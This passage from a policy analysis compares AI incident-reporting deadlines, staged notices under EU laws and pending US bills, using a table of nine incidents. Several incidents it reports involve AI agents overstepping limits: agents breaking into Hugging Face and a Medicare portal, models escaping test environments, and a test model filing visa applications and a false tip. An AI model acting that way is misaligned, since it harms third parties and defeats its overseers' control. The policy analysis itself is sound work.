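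Shortening either the lag or the window can also have little effect if the other stays long. Starting from a nine-day lag and a 15-day window, cutting only the lag to one day leaves 0.4%, and cutting only the window to three days leaves 1.6%, while making both cuts leaves 25%.

The benefit of a shorter deadline also depends on h, the time in which half of the remaining harm occurs. If h were two hours, only about one part in 17 million of the harm would still be to come after a one-day lag and a 24-hour window. If h were 60 days, a one-day lag would leave 95% still to come at the end of a 72-hour window and 83% at the end of a 15-day one. Shortening the window makes the most difference when h is between these extremes. With a one-day lag, replacing 15 days with 72 hours raises the share of harm still to come when the window ends by at most 47 percentage points, when h is about six days. With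 a nine-day lag, the largest increase is 25 points, when h is 12 days.

The formula fails for several kinds of incident:

- **Repeated incidents.** Harm that comes in bursts doesn't fade steadily. The formula would treat OpenAI's problem as nearly over after the takeover of its software store, when the worst attack was still to come.
- **Many victims.** An attack that spreads does more harm each day at first. If the number of victims doubled every two days for ten days, seven-eighths of them would still be safe on day four, so an early warning would be worth far more than the formula implies.
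- **Slow harms.** Someone who stops taking medicine on a chatbot's advice may fall ill weeks later. Nearly all the harm is still to come when the provider withdraws the faulty update, but a report prevents it only if somebody reaches the patient.
- **Sudden containment.** Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which stopped that attack. A report a week later had nothing left to stop, whatever the formula gives.

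### Nine incidents against three windows

The next table applies three reporting windows to nine incidents as if the law had covered them all, though none was clearly reportable under the American state laws. Each window starts when the developer is first known to have noticed the problem. For the Hugging Face attack, that is 20 July, when OpenAI found a link between its agents and the break-in. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in "mid-September", which the table treats as 15 September.

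| Incident | Window starts | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o | 27 April 2025 | 28 April | 30 April | 12 May | About 29 April |
| Grok's abusive posts | 8 July 2025 | 9 July | 11 July | 23 July | 8 July |
| GTG-1002 campaign | About 15 September 2025 | 16 September | 18 September | 30 September | About 25 September, for the use of Claude |
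| Grok's sexualized images | 2 January 2026 | 3 January | 5 January | 17 January | Mostly 8 January |
| Takeover of OpenAI's software store | 27 June 2026 | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July | 5 July |
| Break-in to OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July 2026 | 20 July | 22 July | 3 August | 19 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August | 13 July |
| Medicare files | 12 August 2026 | 13 August | 15 August | 27 August | Access ended 19 June; portal offline 15 September |
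| False tip in Philadelphia | 28 September 2026 | 29 September | 1 October | 13 October | 18 July |

In all nine cases, a report filed on the last day of a 15-day window would have come after the harm had ended, although in the Medicare case it would still have come before the portal went offline. A report filed at 72 hours would have come before containment in three cases: the GTG-1002 campaign, Grok's sexualized images and the takeover of the software store. A report filed at 24 hours would also have come before containment of the GPT-4o update, by about a day.

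Officials would have gained little from some of these reports, although there seems to be a fair case for replacing the 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one. India's government had already written to X on 2 January, because Grok's images were public. OpenAI was already changing GPT-4o on the evening it recognized the problem. In the software store case, the responders thought the run could continue.

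A shorter deadline would most plausibly have reduced harm in the GTG-1002 case, because officials could have warned some of the roughly 30 targets while the attackers were still active. But Anthropic contacted the authorities and some of the affected organizations during its ten-day investigation, so a legal deadline could have helped only by making those contacts earlier or more complete.

Nine publicized incidents can't show how often a shorter deadline would help. An incident that a developer reported quietly and officials stopped early might never get enough publicity to appear in such a table.

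### The dispute over 72 hours and 15 days

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was objecting to the bill's whole approach, which included mandatory shutdown capabilities and third-party audits, rather than to the 72-hour deadline.

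Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, gave developers 15 days to report an incident. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed also requiring them to notify law enforcement of imminent threats within 24 hours. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed it.

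The Chamber of Progress argued that developers would have to spend time and resources "preparing for hypothetical risks" instead of dealing with demonstrated harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). This is a reasonable complaint about safety plans and risk assessments, but a much weaker one about incident reports, which a company files only after something has happened. It also isn't a reason to prefer a 15-day deadline to a 72-hour one.

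Legislators kept the window at 15 days but narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July 2025 version covered theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control that caused any amount of property damage, and deception of the developer even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. Under the final law, theft of weights counts only if someone is hurt, property damage no longer makes a loss of control reportable, and deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. The final law did lower one threshold, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

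OpenAI might well have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 15 days under the July text, but California officials decided that it had no duty to report under the final text. For this incident, the change in the definition mattered more than any plausible change in the deadline would have.

New York debated the length of the deadline more directly. In 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act with a 72-hour deadline, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her version gave developers 15 days and covered only incidents that had definitely occurred. Negotiators restored the 72-hour deadline and the requirement to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

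The sponsors presented the result as a victory over industry. Assembly member Alex Bores said the compromise proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and state senator Andrew Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to write their own safety laws. Neither statement explains why 72 hours is better than, say, five days. Hochul seems to have wanted 15 days mainly to match California. Matching laws make compliance easier for a company that operates in both states, but California could have matched New York by moving to 72 hours.

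The compromise kept the shorter deadline, but the sponsors gave up a rule in the legislature's version that would have prevented companies from releasing unsafe models. That rule could have stopped some harms before they began.

A long deadline did not win White House support for Utah's HB 286, which would have given developers 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Eight months later, the same administration demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately.

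### Proposals pending in December 2026

| Proposal | Deadline for a developer's report | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives | 72 hours | Introduced 23 July; under revision |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | None mentioned in a law firm's summary; 72 hours for outside evaluators | Private draft |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Immediately | Announced, with no stated penalty |
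| California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 | 48 hours | Not binding; needs legislation |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, down from 15 days in an earlier discussion draft, and defines incidents more broadly than California does. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists loss of control and unauthorized access to weights without mentioning injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify.

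The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, but its supporters can reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act affects which deadline would apply. The July text would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. Its sponsors wanted a uniform national standard, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office. Trahan's 19 November outline would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for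 One AI Rulebook* (2026). A 48-hour rule in California could then apply alongside a federal 72-hour rule. If the state's definition of an incident were narrower, lawyers might still dispute which rule protects the public more.

The technology trade group CCIA wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers every kind of state AI law, so it can't be used to work out what a 72-hour deadline would cost.

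Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of certain listed kinds. Their reports could reveal risks that a developer has overlooked or would prefer not to report. However, the department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It couldn't block a model over a smaller risk, however quickly that risk was reported.

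The White House demand has the shortest deadline and the weakest visible enforcement. The Super Intelligence Force said it would not tolerate late reports, but its statement named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the statement did not explain how officials would monitor compliance. It is also unclear which law a company would break by missing the deadline. Companies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government.

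Of the four, only California's recommendations would shorten a deadline already in force. A four-person expert panel advised on them after Newsom ordered a review in September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on audits, a "kill switch" and a wider definition of reportable incidents, but did not mention the reporting window, which the recommendations would cut from 15 days to 48 hours.

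CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The recommendations have a good chance of reaching the legislature, but legislators may rewrite parts of them, as they did with SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

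The panel's proposal is stronger than a shorter deadline alone because it would also let officials act on an early report. They could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, which should reduce the risk of another decision like the one in June.

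### Lowering the trigger

A lower trigger makes an incident reportable earlier, possibly before it harms anyone. In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and advocates of stronger regulation want the same, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Broadening the definition of a reportable incident can have a much larger effect than shortening the deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the activity its responders found on 27 June, it could have done so before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under California's current definition, even a one-hour deadline would not have required a report by then.

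The drawback of a shorter deadline is more reports, many of them about nothing serious. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A small team could read dozens of reports a year, but the number could grow quickly as developers run more agents and search their records more thoroughly. If one agent run in ten million met the definition of a reportable incident, a billion runs would produce 100 reports.

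If a lower trigger brought in more reports, officials would need a way to pick out the urgent ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they include people at companies that file incident reports and at the agency that receives them. Without triage, a lower trigger could delay the response to a serious report by burying it among trivial ones.

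### Telling the affected party directly

When an agent has entered somebody's system, the owner can often do more than a state office, because the owner can close the weakness, replace stolen passwords and check for damage. A duty to tell the owner directly also avoids the problem of a report reaching an office in Sacramento when the victim is in Canberra.

The Medicare case gives a rough idea of the benefit. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on 13 August, a day after its security team documented the breach, and the agency had reacted as quickly as it later did, the portal would have gone offline around 18 August instead of 15 September, reducing the exposure by about four weeks. A 24-hour report to a Californian office would have achieved this only if officials there had passed it on to the agency.

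A developer can only notify victims it can identify, and an agent's records may show an internet address but not who owns the system. The message also has to reach somebody who will read it promptly, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia did not. A rule would need to require developers to try repeatedly and by more than one route, and governments and large companies would need to publish a contact who is always available.

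Some affected parties have nothing urgent to do when they learn of an incident. UA.News reports that Anthropic told the State Department a test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2026 and one in May. The department had processed none of them. Earlier notice would have let staff discard the applications sooner, but it would not have prevented much harm.

### Requiring containment first

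The most direct alternative is a duty to stop the harm. A law could require a developer to suspend the agents involved, withdraw a faulty update or block an attacker's accounts within a few hours of discovering the problem.

In the formula above, if discovery takes one day and half of the remaining harm occurs every two days, about 65% of the harm is still to come six hours after discovery. Complete containment at that point would prevent all of that remaining harm. A report filed 72 hours after discovery would arrive with 25% still to come, and officials might prevent some of it. If discovery takes nine days, containment within six hours would prevent only about 4% of the harm, so a six-hour containment duty would prevent little without good detection.

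California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A July 2025 committee amendment to SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they could. The November 2026 recommendations return to the stronger rule and add outside verification. Verification is worthwhile because a developer can believe it has contained a problem when it hasn't. For example, OpenAI's 5 July fix kept its agents off the internet for only three days.

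A strict time limit would have drawbacks, and it wouldn't stop every harm. Developers would sometimes stop harmless work because of false alarms. A hurried rollback can also disrupt a service that hundreds of millions of people use, which is why OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw the GPT-4o update. Staff who shut down a system in a rush may erase records that investigators need, so the law should require them to preserve those records. Even with a deadline, a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or remove an attacker from a victim's network by closing an account.

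The law would also have to keep the duty to contain an incident separate from the duty to report it. If the reporting window started only after containment, a developer that failed to contain an incident would never have to report it, even though that is when it most needs outside help. The reporting window should therefore start at discovery.

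## An early incomplete notice or a later complete report

If the reporting window starts at discovery, the developer has to report while its staff are still working out what happened. Lawmakers can require a short notice immediately, allow more time for a complete report, or require both. Outside emergencies, California gives developers 15 days but requires only a few lines, so its officials may get a report that is neither early nor complete.

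### What each report can truthfully contain

In a preliminary notice, a developer can truthfully state what its staff have seen, what they suspect and what they don't yet know. After about a day it can usually answer these questions:

- What did staff or a victim see, and when?
- Which model was involved?
- Is the harm continuing, as far as staff can tell?
- Who may be affected?
- Whom can officials contact?

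A developer that finds the activity in its own records can usually name the model quickly, but a victim often can't, as Hugging Face found in July. It is harder to tell whether the harm is continuing, because early on staff can only report that they haven't seen any more.

Staff usually need weeks to establish an incident's cause, full extent, damage and remedy. They have to search old records for earlier episodes, ask victims what they lost and check that the suspected cause reproduces the fault. CrowdStrike published a preliminary review within five days of its faulty update in July 2024, but did not publish its root cause analysis until 6 August.

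Some facts never become certain. Six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR could still only estimate how many agents had taken part. A report is complete when the developer has finished investigating, but it can still contain mistakes.

### A sample notice

Suppose that an invented company, Developer X, sends this notice on the morning of 4 March:

> Developer X found at 14:00 UTC on 3 March that an agent running its model X-4 had placed unauthorized orders in a medical supplier's system. The first known order dates from 2 March. Developer X stopped the agent at 14:40 and has seen no orders since. It knows of about 40 orders and one affected company, which it has told. It suspects a software bug but has not confirmed this. The duty security officer can be contacted at any hour. Developer X will send its next update on 6 March.

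The company finishes its complete report on 10 April.

| Point | Preliminary notice, 4 March | Complete report, 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 2 March | 26 February |
| Orders | About 40 | 212, of which suppliers shipped 31 |
| Affected companies | One | Three |
| End of the activity | No orders seen since 3 March | A second copy of the agent placed orders until the evening of 5 March |
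| Cause | Suspected software bug | An employee had connected a test to live ordering systems |
| Damage | Not stated | $64,000 in returned goods and staff time; no patient went without supplies |
| Remedy | Agent stopped | Orders cancelled; test agents can no longer reach live ordering systems |

The notice was truthful, although almost every figure in it turned out to be wrong or too low. Developer X correctly wrote that it had "seen no orders since" and did not claim that the incident was over, which would have been false. Early counts tend to be too low because they include only what staff have found so far.

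The notice could also have helped despite its errors. If officials had passed it to other medical suppliers on 4 March, the two remaining victims could have checked their recent orders and found the second copy of the agent a day before it stopped. Knowing the correct cause would have made little difference to them that day. By 10 April, the last unauthorized order was 36 days old.

### How staged reporting works

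Several European laws require an early notice and a fuller report later. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a looser version of this scheme for breaches of personal data. The nearest American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

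| Law | First notice | Next report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the 72-hour report |
| DORA | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the latest intermediate report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | For an exploited flaw, 14 days after a fix is available; for a severe incident, one month after the 72-hour report |
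| GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware | In phases, without undue further delay | No fixed date |
| CIRCIA, not yet in effect | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred | Promptly, when there is substantial new information | No fixed date |

Under NIS2 (EUR-Lex, 2022), the 24-hour message is only an early warning. The company indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. In the 72-hour report, it gives a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any "indicators of compromise", which are traces, such as internet addresses, that other organizations can look for in their own systems. The final report covers the likely root cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on when that report is due, the company sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of finishing its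 work on the incident.

NIS2 also requires the national response team or regulator to answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. A company that expects help has an incentive to report early. The American AI laws require no such response to developers.

DORA's reporting rules are more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), the first notice gives the time the firm detected the incident. The intermediate report adds the time the incident began, which investigators usually learn only after looking back through the records. It also covers the effects on clients and the firm's temporary measures. The final report gives the root causes, costs and losses.

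Suppose a bank notices a failure at 09:00 on a Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00. Its first notice is due by 19:00 that day. If it files at 19:00, the intermediate report is due by 19:00 on Thursday, even if nothing has changed. The bank must update that report when normal service returns and file the final report within a month of the latest update. If the bank takes five days to classify the incident as major, its first notice is due four hours after that, so slow classification can postpone all the deadlines.

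Many smaller financial firms can wait until noon on the next working day if a reporting deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, but banks and trading venues can't do this for their first two reports. The distinction would matter for AI too, since most of the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer whose product has a flaw that attackers are already using must file a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround, according to Taylor Wessing, which dates these duties from 11 September 2026. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from filing a "final" report about a model it hadn't repaired. The rule would also need an outer time limit, because otherwise a developer that never found a remedy would never owe the report.

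Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organization has 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It should describe the kind of breach, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the response, and name a contact. It may send missing details in phases as it learns them, and it must give reasons if it misses the deadline.

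### CIRCIA's unfinished rule

Under CIRCIA, a company would report an incident within 72 hours and send supplements when it learns something substantial. It would have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Because CIRCIA has no 24-hour warning for ordinary incidents, officials would hear about them later than under NIS2, but the first report could contain more.

None of this is in effect. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target for finishing it, and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and no final text appears to have come out since. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress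 passed the law.

The delay comes partly from the law's reach. It would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Poireault (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. Companies have objected to its cost, the breadth of its definitions and its overlap with other federal reporting duties. There are far fewer frontier developers, so a staged reporting rule for them should be easier to draft and run.

### What the AI laws provide

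New York's four items (the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement and whether it arose from internal use) would fit in a preliminary notice. In the first few days, though, an official would most need to know whether the harm is continuing, who may be affected and whom to call, and the list doesn't include these. A developer could include or omit them in its short statement.

The explanation of why an incident qualifies may be the hardest item to complete early. The developer has to apply a legal definition to facts it is still collecting, and its lawyers will want to review the answer. By contrast, anyone on the response team could write down whether the agent was still running.

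New York could fix much of this without a new law. According to IRMI's account of the Act, the state office must create a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, which seems to let the office add questions to the form. It may not be able to make developers answer them, but most companies would probably answer a question like "Is the incident continuing?"

The state couldn't add a follow-up report so easily. Under the Act, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, with no deadline. In the invented case, Developer X could leave its notice uncorrected, and the state's file would still record 40 orders and one victim. New York may get better follow-up if it accepts a future federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own. Developers using the substitute would have to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them, so New York would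 receive every stage if the federal rule required staged reports.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows an incomplete first report but sets no date for completing it. It gives providers another reason to notify early, because during an investigation they may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause until they have informed the authorities. Of the AI rules, only the voluntary Code of Practice sets dates for both updates and a final report.

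### Objections to an early notice

Staff who have a day to decide will report some events that turn out to be harmless. If nine notices in ten are false alarms and each takes two hours to check, officials spend 20 hours for every real incident they find. That is worth it if the real incident is an agent running out of control in a hospital's systems, but not if it is a chatbot that was rude to users for a few hours. Whether early notices justify the time spent on false alarms therefore depends largely on how serious an event has to be before the law covers it.

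European regulators already plan for notices that prove unnecessary. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, accepts an early warning under NIS2 before the company can define the impact, even if the incident may not be significant. DORA lets a firm reclassify a major incident as non-major. An AI law could make it equally simple to withdraw a notice.

A false alarm does more damage if officials overreact to it, as they may have done in June 2026, when Anthropic had to disable two models. A phone call is a sensible first response to most preliminary notices.

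A second worry is that reporting draws responders away from containment. A report due on 19 July, for example, could have interrupted the people trying to stop OpenAI's agents. The NIS2 recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, limit the early warning to the information needed to make the authorities aware of the incident and to let the company ask for help. They also state that reporting should not divert resources from handling the incident.

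An eighty-word notice takes only a few minutes to write. Most of the time goes to deciding whether the law applies, getting approval and adapting the same facts to different forms. A developer can appoint someone outside the response team to do this, and lawmakers can reduce the work. Financial supervisors cut DORA's reporting template from 84 fields to 59 and left seven mandatory fields in the first notice, according to TradeInformer's *ESAs’ first DORA incident report logs 3,383 major ICT disruptions*. A firm that can't meet a DORA deadline may also tell the authority beforehand and explain why, which is better than sending guesses to be on time.

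Duplicate reports are harder to avoid. A frontier developer could have to report one serious incident to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU's AI Office, with different deadlines and forms. The NIS2 recitals encourage countries to set up a single entry point for reports required under several laws. CIRCIA would exempt companies that report to another federal agency that has a suitable agreement with CISA. The American states have no shared form for AI incidents, although three of them ask for nearly the same information.

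Errors in an early notice can also persist. An official who reads that one company was affected may not look for a second, and a journalist who obtains the notice may repeat its figures for months. Waiting doesn't reliably prevent errors, though. Anthropic took about two months to publish its GTG-1002 report and still had to correct its summary a day later.

A better safeguard is to mark each statement as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and to set the date of the next update in advance. DORA's intermediate report does the second well. Because it is due even when nothing has changed, someone at the firm has to reread the first notice within three days. In the invented case, the update promised for 6 March would have replaced the claim about the last order with news of a second agent. Under the American AI laws, making that correction is voluntary.

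Developers also need to know that they won't be penalized for correcting an honest mistake. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A preliminary notice with an honest mistake should fall within that exemption. An explicit rule would still be useful, because a lawyer with a few hours to approve a notice may cut any sentence that could prove wrong.

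Lawyers also worry about the legal exposure that Hoefer describes, because a preliminary notice is dated proof of what the company knew. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but the state office must consider passing them to the Attorney General, who can seek fines. IRMI's account of the Act mentions no limit on using a report in court. Private parties cannot sue under the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

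Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, trace this problem to a conflict between learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. They reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few pursue both aims, because the two usually call for opposite designs. They give the example of a voluntary system meant for learning, which fails if the prospect of fines deters people from using it. A developer with a legal duty to report can't simply stay silent, but it can interpret the definition of an incident narrowly and write as little as the form allows.

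Existing laws give companies that report some protection. Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying must not increase a company's liability. CIRCIA also generally keeps the report out of evidence in court, along with drafts that staff create solely to prepare it, and limits when regulators can base enforcement on information they obtained solely through the report. It doesn't protect logs, emails and other records that exist anyway, so a victim can still use them to prove what happened.

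CIRCIA's approach would suit a preliminary AI notice. Developers could write more freely in the first days, and courts could still use the underlying records and the complete report. The law would need an exception for cases about late or knowingly false notices, because the notice is the main evidence in those cases. Without that exception, the reporting deadline would be hard to enforce.

The last objection is that early notices could flood the recipient. Under DORA, financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). That rate implies nearly 19,000 firms. If every incident produced a first notice, one intermediate report and a final report, the authorities would receive more than 10,000 documents a year. Many national offices share that work, whereas each American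 state sends its AI reports to one or two offices.

Reports also arrive in bursts. The monthly average under DORA was 282, but nocash.ro's summary of the supervisors' findings describes spikes in February, April and May. One cause was the February failure of TARGET2, a payment system that many European banks share. A fault in a widely used AI model could have a similar effect if every business that relied on it had to report. The American AI laws avoid this by placing the duty on the developer, so a single fault should normally produce one mandatory report.

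Officials are more likely to receive many small reports about separate agent runs. They can manage the volume by sorting notices on two or three fixed questions, such as whether the harm is continuing and whether it affects anyone outside the company. New York already gives priority to developers' reports, which its office must review, while its review of reports from the public is optional. In November 2026, CISA added standard categories for attackers' behaviour to its voluntary reporting form. MeriTalk reports that these should help the agency connect incidents that look unrelated.

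### How often companies report on time

The largest body of evidence comes from medical devices. American manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in certain ways. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4.43 million such reports from September 2019 to December 2022. They compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

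| Time until the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, describes over 1.2 million reports as missing the deadline. That figure includes reports with unusable dates as well as the roughly 600,000 that were demonstrably late. Among reports with valid dates, 16% were late.

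Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months, which suggests that manufacturers that miss the deadline are usually not just taking a few extra days to check. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so enforcement against a handful of companies could make reporting much more timely overall. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers thought more active enforcement by the FDA could deter late reporting.

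Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those for the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest. But about 7% of all death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports. Manufacturers may give priority to deaths but find complex devices harder to investigate. The study couldn't establish why reports were late or whether the lateness harmed anyone, and manufacturers may have misreported some dates.

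Manufacturers had 30 days to report, twice California's ordinary window, and nearly one report in six still lacked usable dates. A longer deadline therefore doesn't guarantee even basic completeness. A form that rejected impossible dates would probably help more than another two weeks.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to AI. Device makers file huge numbers of routine reports, many about malfunctions that hurt nobody, while a frontier developer might file a few serious ones a year. Its senior staff would know about each one, which should make it more likely to report on time. On the other hand, device makers have had decades to build reporting departments. The concentration of late reports among a few companies seems the result most likely to apply to AI, because there are so few frontier developers that one careless company could file most of the late reports.

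DORA's first results show less about punctuality, because the headline figures count incidents rather than late reports, but they do suggest problems with quality. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, points to inconsistent reporting practices across the EU and to supervisors' plans for better data in 2026. Even with detailed templates and three reporting stages, the reports were not uniform in the first year.

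System failures and external events were the main causes of the DORA incidents, and only 10% of the incidents concerned cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. A bank usually notices a payment failure quickly because customers complain. An AI agent's intrusion into someone else's system can go unnoticed for weeks, so a rule that works well for system failures at banks may produce far fewer timely reports about agents.

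Under NIS2, countries send the EU's cybersecurity agency a quarterly summary of the incidents reported to them. The directive doesn't require these summaries to include how many reports were on time or how often the 24-hour warnings proved wrong. The second figure would be especially valuable for AI policy, because policymakers could use it to directly test the objections about false alarms and errors. A state that introduced preliminary notices for AI could collect this figure from the start by comparing each notice with the complete report.

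Completeness can also mean the share of incidents that are reported at all. In aviation, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of the reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff were the only source for 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had also reported.

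AI incidents are harder to recognize than bird strikes, so expecting a similar 91% would be optimistic. But using several sources could work well for AI incidents too. Hugging Face had the clearest records of the attack on its systems, and OpenAI had the records that identified the agents, so neither company could have written a complete report alone. If both had sent officials a preliminary notice in the same week, the officials could have compared the times and told each company about the other.

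## What a report is useful for after containment

Even if both companies had reported promptly, officials would have heard from them only after the attack on Hugging Face ended, because OpenAI took another week to recognize its own agents. Officials could still have helped the companies work out what the agents had taken, and asked whether the agents had entered anyone else's systems.

A report has at least eight uses after containment, some more urgent than others. The times below are rough estimates based on past incidents, not legal limits.

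| Use | How soon the report should arrive | Example | What a late report can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning others with the same weakness | Hours or days | CERT-EU warned about ARTEX two weeks after the European Commission detected an attack | Protect organizations that attackers have already reached |
| Finding victims who don't know about the incident | Days, and before their logs expire | OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare files | Recover logs that the victim has deleted |
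| Preserving evidence | Hours or days | METR studied about 1,300 saved transcripts of OpenAI's agents | Restore records that the developer has overwritten |
| Stopping a repeat | Before the system restarts | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after closing its agents' route to the internet | Prevent a repeat that has already happened |
| Finding the cause | Weeks | CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis 18 days after its faulty update | Replace evidence that nobody kept |
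| Seeing patterns across companies | Months | Four developers disclosed unauthorized actions by their agents between July and October 2026 | Help companies that made the same mistake in the meantime |
| Assigning responsibility | Months or years | California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face | Undo the harm |
| Revising rules | Months or years | Australia is considering mandatory reports after the Medicare incident | Usually, apply a new duty to past conduct |

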